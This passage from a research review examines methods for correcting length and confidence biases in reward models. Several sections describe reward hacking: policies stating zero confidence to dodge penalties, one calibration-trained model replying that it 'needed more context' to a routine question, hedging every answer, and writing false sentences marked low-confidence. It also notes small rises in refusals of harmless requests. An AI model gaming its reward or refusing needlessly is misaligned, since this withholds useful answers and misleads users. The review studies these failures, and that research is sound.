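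This could also affect hedging, because a developer who believes the correction has made a reward neutral on length may be training with a weaker version of the length penalty in the λ experiment. The re-test didn't include hedges or stated confidence, so the effect on hedging is still a prediction.

Correcting the reward models had small effects on the answers they selected. When picking the best of 64 answers to the general instructions, two corrected models did slightly worse than the originals, two did slightly better and one did about the same. Accuracy on the maths problems changed by less than a point for four models and fell by 3.6 points for the AllenAI model.

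Fein and Lamparth also have an interest in the result of this comparison, because they wrote both the re-test and a competing correction. Their correction compares long and short answers to the same prompt, and it moved all five within-prompt correlations towards zero on the general instructions. They ran Huang and colleagues' method at a standard setting without tuning it for each reward model. The table still supports the general point that a correction should be fitted and checked on answers to the same prompt.

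### Keeping the reward for length where it belongs

If raters want long answers to some questions and short ones to others, any uniform correction will be wrong for one group. Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, built a reward model that adjusts to the prompt:

r(x, y) = quality(x, y) + w(x) × length reward(x, y)

The model learns to set w, the weight on the length reward, from the prompt alone. Training pushes the quality score to be uncorrelated with length and the length reward to be strongly correlated with length.

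They trained it on the WebGPT comparisons and compared it with an ordinary reward model and two uniform corrections. The first, tested by Singhal and colleagues, balances the lengths of chosen and rejected answers in the data. The second, ODIN, by Chen and colleagues (2024), learns separate scores for length and quality and then discards the length score. They then used GPT-4o to compare the resulting policies with the one trained on the ordinary reward model.

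| | Reward model's accuracy | Policy's answer length, in tokens | Policy's wins, losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, before tuning | – | 198 | 16%, 50% |
| Ordinary reward model | 62.2% | 261 | – |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | 125 | 25%, 45% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 206 | 28%, 31% |
| Prompt-dependent length reward | 63.2% | 228 | 37%, 28% |

The prompt-dependent version kept about half of the growth in length and was the only correction that produced a policy better than the ordinary one. Balancing the data produced answers that were clearly worse and far shorter than before tuning. This could be what Lamparth and colleagues call overcorrection or what they call harmful substitution, and the published measurements don't show which.

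The evidence that the method recognises which prompts need detail is somewhat indirect. Bu and colleagues label test pairs "length-sensitive" or "length-neutral" according to whether people chose the longer answer, so the labels depend on people's choices as well as on the questions. A second test, on questions from four Reddit communities, is more convincing because the model's reliance on length roughly tracked how strongly people's ratings rose with length. The policy results come from a single base model and lack error estimates, and the researchers note that not every model and dataset leads to runaway length.

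A prompt-dependent reward should penalise hedges less than a fixed per-token penalty does. An answer about treatment options could keep its qualifications because the prompt calls for detail. A hedge in the answer to a short factual question is more likely to be penalised, and it makes up a large share of the words. The quality score could also continue to penalise hedges, since it is trained on the same raters' choices. Bu and colleagues report length and overall preference but not expressed doubt.

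### Thirty corrections and no measure of confidence

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference tuning, most of them aimed at length, and found no evaluation that measured how confident the resulting policy's answers were. Five methods lowered answer quality in at least one setting. For two of these, including Fein and colleagues' method, the evidence came from the re-test. Evaluations of twelve other methods reported better answers, but only three of those evaluations tracked any named side effect. All three tracked length, and one also tracked refusals. Evaluations of the remaining thirteen methods didn't isolate the correction's effect on answer quality.

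The refusal figures come from tests of a method by Srivastava and colleagues (2026), which trains reward models on examples designed to separate quality from superficial features. Using the corrected reward model to pick the best of several answers raised refusals of harmless requests by 0.1 to 0.7 points compared with the uncorrected one. The increase is very small but worth monitoring.

Park and colleagues (2024) ran the closest published counterpart to the λ experiment. They added a length penalty to Direct Preference Optimization. At the ideal optimum, this penalty is equivalent to subtracting a fixed amount per token from the policy's implicit reward. In one summarisation setting, the share of the tuned model's answers that GPT-4 preferred to the reference answers fell from about 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues consider the drop not statistically significant, while Lamparth and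 colleagues estimate that it is. Asking models tuned this way for a stated confidence, and counting the hedges in their ordinary answers, would be an easy way to replicate the λ experiment with a different training method.

The survey doesn't include Leng and colleagues, who measured stated confidence after tuning because they were trying to correct a bias in confidence, not length.

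## Training experiments that correct confidence, alone or together with length

A developer who wants a tuned model to express doubt when it is warranted can change the raters' instructions or labels, the reward model, the reward calculation during training, or the tests used to decide which trained model is good enough. Most experiments on confidence change the reward model or the reward calculation.

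### Instructions and labels

The easiest correction is to tell raters or judges what not to reward. In the *ClaimDiff-RL* runs that trained on one overall score, the judge had instructions not to reward length by itself and to penalise "strategic hedging" when the image was clear, but the captions still became much shorter. The judge also had instructions to penalise invented details more than missing ones, which made short captions the safer choice, and the instruction about length evidently couldn't cancel that incentive.

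Confidence labels give tighter control because they can change while the text stays the same. In *LOVEC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a paragraph about a topic and put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. In one version, they built preference pairs for Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) in which both answers contained the same sentences. The preferred answer had the scores GPT-4o gave after checking each sentence against web pages, and the rejected answer had different, random scores.

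The two responses in such a pair don't differ in length, formatting or tone, so the policy can learn only which scores belong with which sentences. Llama 3 8B's answers barely changed in length, from 134.3 words to 133.5, and their average factuality rose from 0.72 to 0.74.

When the researchers had models score a fixed text, the rank correlation between confidence and factuality rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.60 after this training. Calibration error barely reflected the improvement, falling from 6 points to 5. A model that gives every sentence about the same score can have a low calibration error if that score is close to its average accuracy, but its scores don't help anyone find the mistakes.

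The training changes the scores but not the prose. In one answer, the model falsely stated that stiff person syndrome "is commonly treated with antibiotics" and rated the sentence 2 out of 10. Software could use that score to hide the sentence or add a hedge, but a reader who skips the scores still sees a false claim stated without a hedge.

### Retraining the reward model

Reward models rarely see a stated confidence level during training, so they have little chance to learn when a high one is deserved. Leng and colleagues supply the missing comparisons in a method they call PPO-M, after Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm they use. They take an existing preference pair and make two copies of each answer, one with a random high confidence score and one with a random low score. They then train the reward model further by minimising the average of

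−log σ(r(better, high) − r(better, low)) − log σ(r(worse, low) − r(worse, high))

The first term raises the score of the high-confidence copy above that of the low-confidence copy for the better answer. The second term does the reverse for the worse answer.

The method needs no new human labels, because the existing preference labels determine whether the reward model should prefer high or low confidence for each answer. But if both answers in a pair are correct, the reward model learns to prefer low confidence on a correct answer. Leng and colleagues kept only pairs with a large gap in score, which should reduce the problem without removing it.

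They retrained a Llama 3 reward model this way and repeated their RewardBench test. The percentages are calculated from their counts.

| What the comparison shows | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Better answer beats worse answer, no confidence scores | 83% | 82% |
| Better answer: high-confidence copy beats low-confidence copy | 97% | 64% |
| Worse answer: high-confidence copy beats low-confidence copy | 94% | 38% |
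| Better answer with low confidence beats worse answer with high confidence | 48% | 69% |

The retrained model no longer has a blanket preference for high confidence. Answer quality now changes that preference by 26 points, compared with about three before retraining. The model still prefers the wrong confidence level more than a third of the time.

### Removing a direction from the reward model

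Fein and colleagues correct a reward model without retraining it. A reward model turns a prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, called activations, and its last layer computes the score from them. The researchers record the activations h for many answers in two versions, one direct and one that opens with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". They average each group and subtract one average from the other. The result, scaled to length one, is a direction p that stands for hedging. They then remove it:

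h′ = h − Σ α(p·h)p

The sum runs over all the directions to be removed, after they have been made perpendicular to each other. The product p·h measures how far the activations extend along p, and α sets how much of that to remove. With h = (3, 4), p = (1, 0) and α = 1, the result is (0, 4).

If the last layer is a weighted sum with weights w, the correction changes the score by −α(p·h)(w·p). It subtracts a measure of hedging, p·h, multiplied by the weight the reward model gives it, w·p. Subtracting a length term from a reward has the same form, except that a program can count length directly but must estimate hedging from the activations.

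After the correction, every model preferred the direct version when it had ranked the plain answers correctly, and the hedged version when it had ranked them wrongly. This is the desired pattern, but splitting the questions this way may exaggerate it, as it may have in the uncorrected results.

Fein and colleagues also removed directions for stated confidence of "low", "medium" and "high". The table shows the correlation between the confidence level a reward model preferred and whether it had identified the correct answer.

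| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation doubled at α = 1 and vanished at 1.5. The formula suggests it vanished because α = 1.5 reverses the activations' component along p, leaving −0.5 times the original amount, whereas α = 1 only removes it. The two Llama-based models lost most of their correlation even at α = 1, presumably because the directions also contained useful information about when confidence was justified. A developer would have to tune α separately for each reward model, using questions with known answers.

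The same method can correct for length, hedging and position (a preference for an answer because of its place in a list) together. Correcting all three lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, while correcting hedging alone left it at 70.1%. Fein and colleagues accepted any loss clearly smaller than five points. That threshold is generous, since five points separate the top five models on the leaderboard, but the actual loss was under one point.

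Another reason to remove both directions together is that removing the hedging direction alone could accidentally change the reward for length. The hedged examples were several words longer than the direct ones, so the hedging direction probably encodes some length too.

No policy was trained on the combined correction, so its effect on answers is unknown. The researchers used the length correction alone to pick the best of 64 answers, which improved the length-controlled win rate for four of the five reward models and raised average accuracy on maths problems from 62.1% to 62.8%. Repeating that test with a correction for hedging added would take little compute.

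Any such test should also control for the scale of the scores. The corrections generally narrowed the score gap between better and worse answers, which has the same effect as a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model. A policy could then look less biased only because training had changed it less.

### Adjusting the reward during training

Leng and colleagues' second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It deletes the stated confidence from an answer, has the reward model score what remains, and then adjusts that score:

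r = r̂ + 2 × (r̂ − m) × (s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the score without the confidence statement, m is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If m is 1, an answer that scores 2 ends up with 2.8 when its stated confidence is 0.9, but only 1.4 when it is 0.2. An answer that scores 0 ends up with −0.8 at a confidence of 0.9 and 0.6 at 0.2.

The formula has some awkward properties. It always returns m at zero confidence, so a policy can avoid a low score for any bad answer by stating no confidence in it. At full confidence it doubles the answer's distance from the average, including any part that comes from length. It also favours extreme confidence levels, because a policy that expects to score even slightly above average does best by stating full confidence.

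Leng and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with both methods. The table shows their results averaged over six sets of questions, which the models answered after reasoning step by step. AUROC again measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Training | Llama 3: calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy | Mistral: calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
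| Supervised only | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Ordinary PPO, some prompts ask for confidence | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| PPO-M | 0.26 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| PPO-C | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Both methods reduced calibration error without lowering accuracy. For Llama 3, though, AUROC was no better than with ordinary PPO. The model seems to have lowered its confidence fairly evenly instead of learning to be less confident in answers that were more likely to be wrong. Mistral did learn this to some extent.

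These averages don't support the paper's claim that ordinary PPO makes calibration worse. Llama 3's calibration error fell because its accuracy rose by six points while its confidence hardly moved.

The third row helps explain when tuning inflates confidence. PPO there used the ordinary reward model, but a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for a confidence score. If Llama 3 was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was roughly its accuracy plus its calibration error, which gives 0.93 after supervised training, 0.94 after ordinary PPO and 0.99 when some training prompts asked for scores. So the reward model's bias apparently had little effect on stated confidence until training produced confidence statements for it to score. That could be why stated confidence did not change when Lamparth and colleagues trained on general requests without a length penalty. Mistral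 showed no comparable rise, but its confidence was already about 0.96 before PPO.

PPO-M and PPO-C both scored close to ordinary PPO on two tests of chat ability. Llama 3 scored 8.00 on MT-Bench with ordinary PPO, 8.05 with PPO-M and 7.87 with PPO-C. On the harder Arena-Hard, it scored 14.6, 14.1 and 13.7, in the same order. The main results don't include answer lengths or counts of hedges, so they can't show whether correcting stated confidence made answers wordier or changed their hedging.

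Leng and colleagues also added their confidence comparisons to DPO. Mistral's calibration error, averaged in the same way, fell from 0.33 to 0.18, and its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.66. But further DPO on the same pairs without confidence scores lowered the error to 0.24 and raised AUROC to 0.61, so more than half of the drop in calibration error came from the extra training data.

### Rewards that check the facts

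PPO-M uses raters' judgments to determine when confidence is deserved, and PPO-C uses the reward model's score. Both can therefore reward confidence in a widely believed error. Where a program or a fact-checking model can determine whether an answer is correct, the reward can use that result directly.

Zhang and colleagues did so in a reinforcement learning version of LoVeC. Each answer earns

λ × average over sentences of [1 + (f log c + (1 − f) log(1 − c)) / R_max]

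where f is the sentence's factuality, c is its stated confidence, and λ and R_max set the scale. For a false sentence, the part with the logarithms is −0.22 at a confidence of 0.2 and −2.30 at 0.9. For a true sentence it is −1.61 and −0.11. The penalty for a wrong claim grows ever more steeply as confidence approaches certainty.

With this kind of penalty, a policy does best by stating its actual chance of being right. The same is true of the Brier score, the squared difference between confidence and correctness. The plain difference favours extreme confidence values, as PPO-C does. On fixed texts, calibration error was 2.5 points with the logarithmic reward, 8.7 with the squared one and 10.8 with the plain one.

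Answers shortened from 134.3 words to 130.6, and factuality rose from 0.72 to 0.73. The researchers also read 100 answers per method and found no systematic repetition or copying. This is good evidence that training can improve stated confidence without making answers longer or less accurate. It is weaker evidence about wordiness in general, because the prompts asked for a single paragraph.

Factuality held up although the reward did little to protect it. In the published code, a true sentence with a confidence of 10 earns 33.1 points and a false one with a confidence of 0 earns 31.6, so nearly all the reward is for assigning the right confidence. With longer training, a model might learn to write more false sentences and give them low confidence.

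### Rewarding doubt regardless of knowledge

A policy rewarded only for calibration can succeed by knowing nothing. Suppose it has a chance p of being right, states that chance honestly, and loses the square of the difference between its confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Its expected reward is

−p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = −p(1 − p)

This is zero when the policy is always right and also when it is always wrong and says so. At p = 0.7 it is −0.21, so the policy would do better by deliberately answering wrong and saying so.

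Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Before Answering*, observed this failure. They trained a model first for correct answers and then for calibrated confidence alone. In the second stage, the confidence reward rose while the length of the answers collapsed. When asked a routine question about parallel vectors, the model stated a confidence of 0.003 and replied that it needed more context, a response that was well calibrated but useless to the person asking.

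Adding a point for each correct answer removes the incentive. The reward becomes y − (c − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Li and colleagues take this formula from Damani and colleagues (2026). When the stated confidence c equals the probability p of being right, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². A policy that is right 70% of the time now has an expected reward of 0.49, while one that refuses everything gets 0.

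Li and colleagues' own method has the model state its confidence before answering. One reward depends on how closely that confidence matches the share of correct answers among several attempts, and the other depends on whether the answer is correct. Each reward affects only its own part of the text. With this method, Qwen 2.5 7B's calibration error on maths problems was 0.10, compared with 0.46 after training for accuracy alone. Separating the rewards prevented a collapse in accuracy, but accuracy was still lower, at 47.9% instead of 51.5%.

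Other recent rewards also include a term for correctness. *CalibraRL* (2026) gives a right answer +1 and a wrong one −1, then subtracts a squared confidence penalty, so a wrong answer can never score above −1, however low the model's confidence. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines rewards for accuracy and squared error with rewards for coverage, roughly the share of questions a model can answer within a set error rate. Removing the squared-error term did little harm and sometimes helped, so scoring each answer's confidence separately may not be essential.

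Rewarding hedges carries the same risk. In the invented reward, a bonus of 0.8 points per hedge would cancel the penalty, but a bonus of 1.0 would make every hedge worth 0.2 points, so the policy would learn to hedge right and wrong answers alike. Players in the Marvin game made good decisions because hedges marked the wrong answers. If the agent had hedged every answer, they could not have used the hedges to tell which were wrong. Training should therefore aim to match expressed confidence to correctness, and more hedging is an improvement only where it brings them closer.

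### Correcting length and hedging in one reward

*ClaimDiff-RL* addresses confidence and length in a trained policy, but the policy writes image captions, and the correction discourages hedging. One of the rewards compares the errors in a caption with those in a reference caption. This reward kept captions long because it counts omissions as errors.

The separate penalty on ambiguous phrases reduced their frequency from 1.75 to 0.89 per hundred words. Invented details fell slightly, from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption, and missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80. The policy became less hedged while its captions stayed long. That would be worrying in a chatbot answering questions it can't settle, but it was mostly reasonable here because the image usually showed which claim was right.

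That penalty only counts phrases, and the judge alone checks whether a doubt was justified. A version for factual questions would need a similar check, so that a long answer could keep "I'm not sure" on the one claim where doubt is justified but gain nothing from hedging the rest.

### Checking the trained model's answers

The limits of a fixed test set apply to these corrections as much as to length penalties. According to Lamparth and colleagues, correcting several biases together doesn't remove them.

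They recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) alongside correctness in the trained model's answers. They also ask developers to report how the correction changed the scale of the scores. Studying wordiness and doubt requires at least two measures of confidence, one for the confidence level the model states and one for its wording. LoVeC improved the confidence scores given after each sentence without aiming to change the wording, while *ClaimDiff-RL* reduced ambiguous wording without asking for a confidence level. Neither result shows how the other measure would change.

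A direct comparison would start from one supervised model and train four policies with different rewards: the original, one corrected for length, one corrected for confidence, and one corrected for both. All four would answer the same ordinary questions, including some they don't know the answers to. Counting words and hedges separately for right and wrong answers would show whether correcting both preserved useful hedging.
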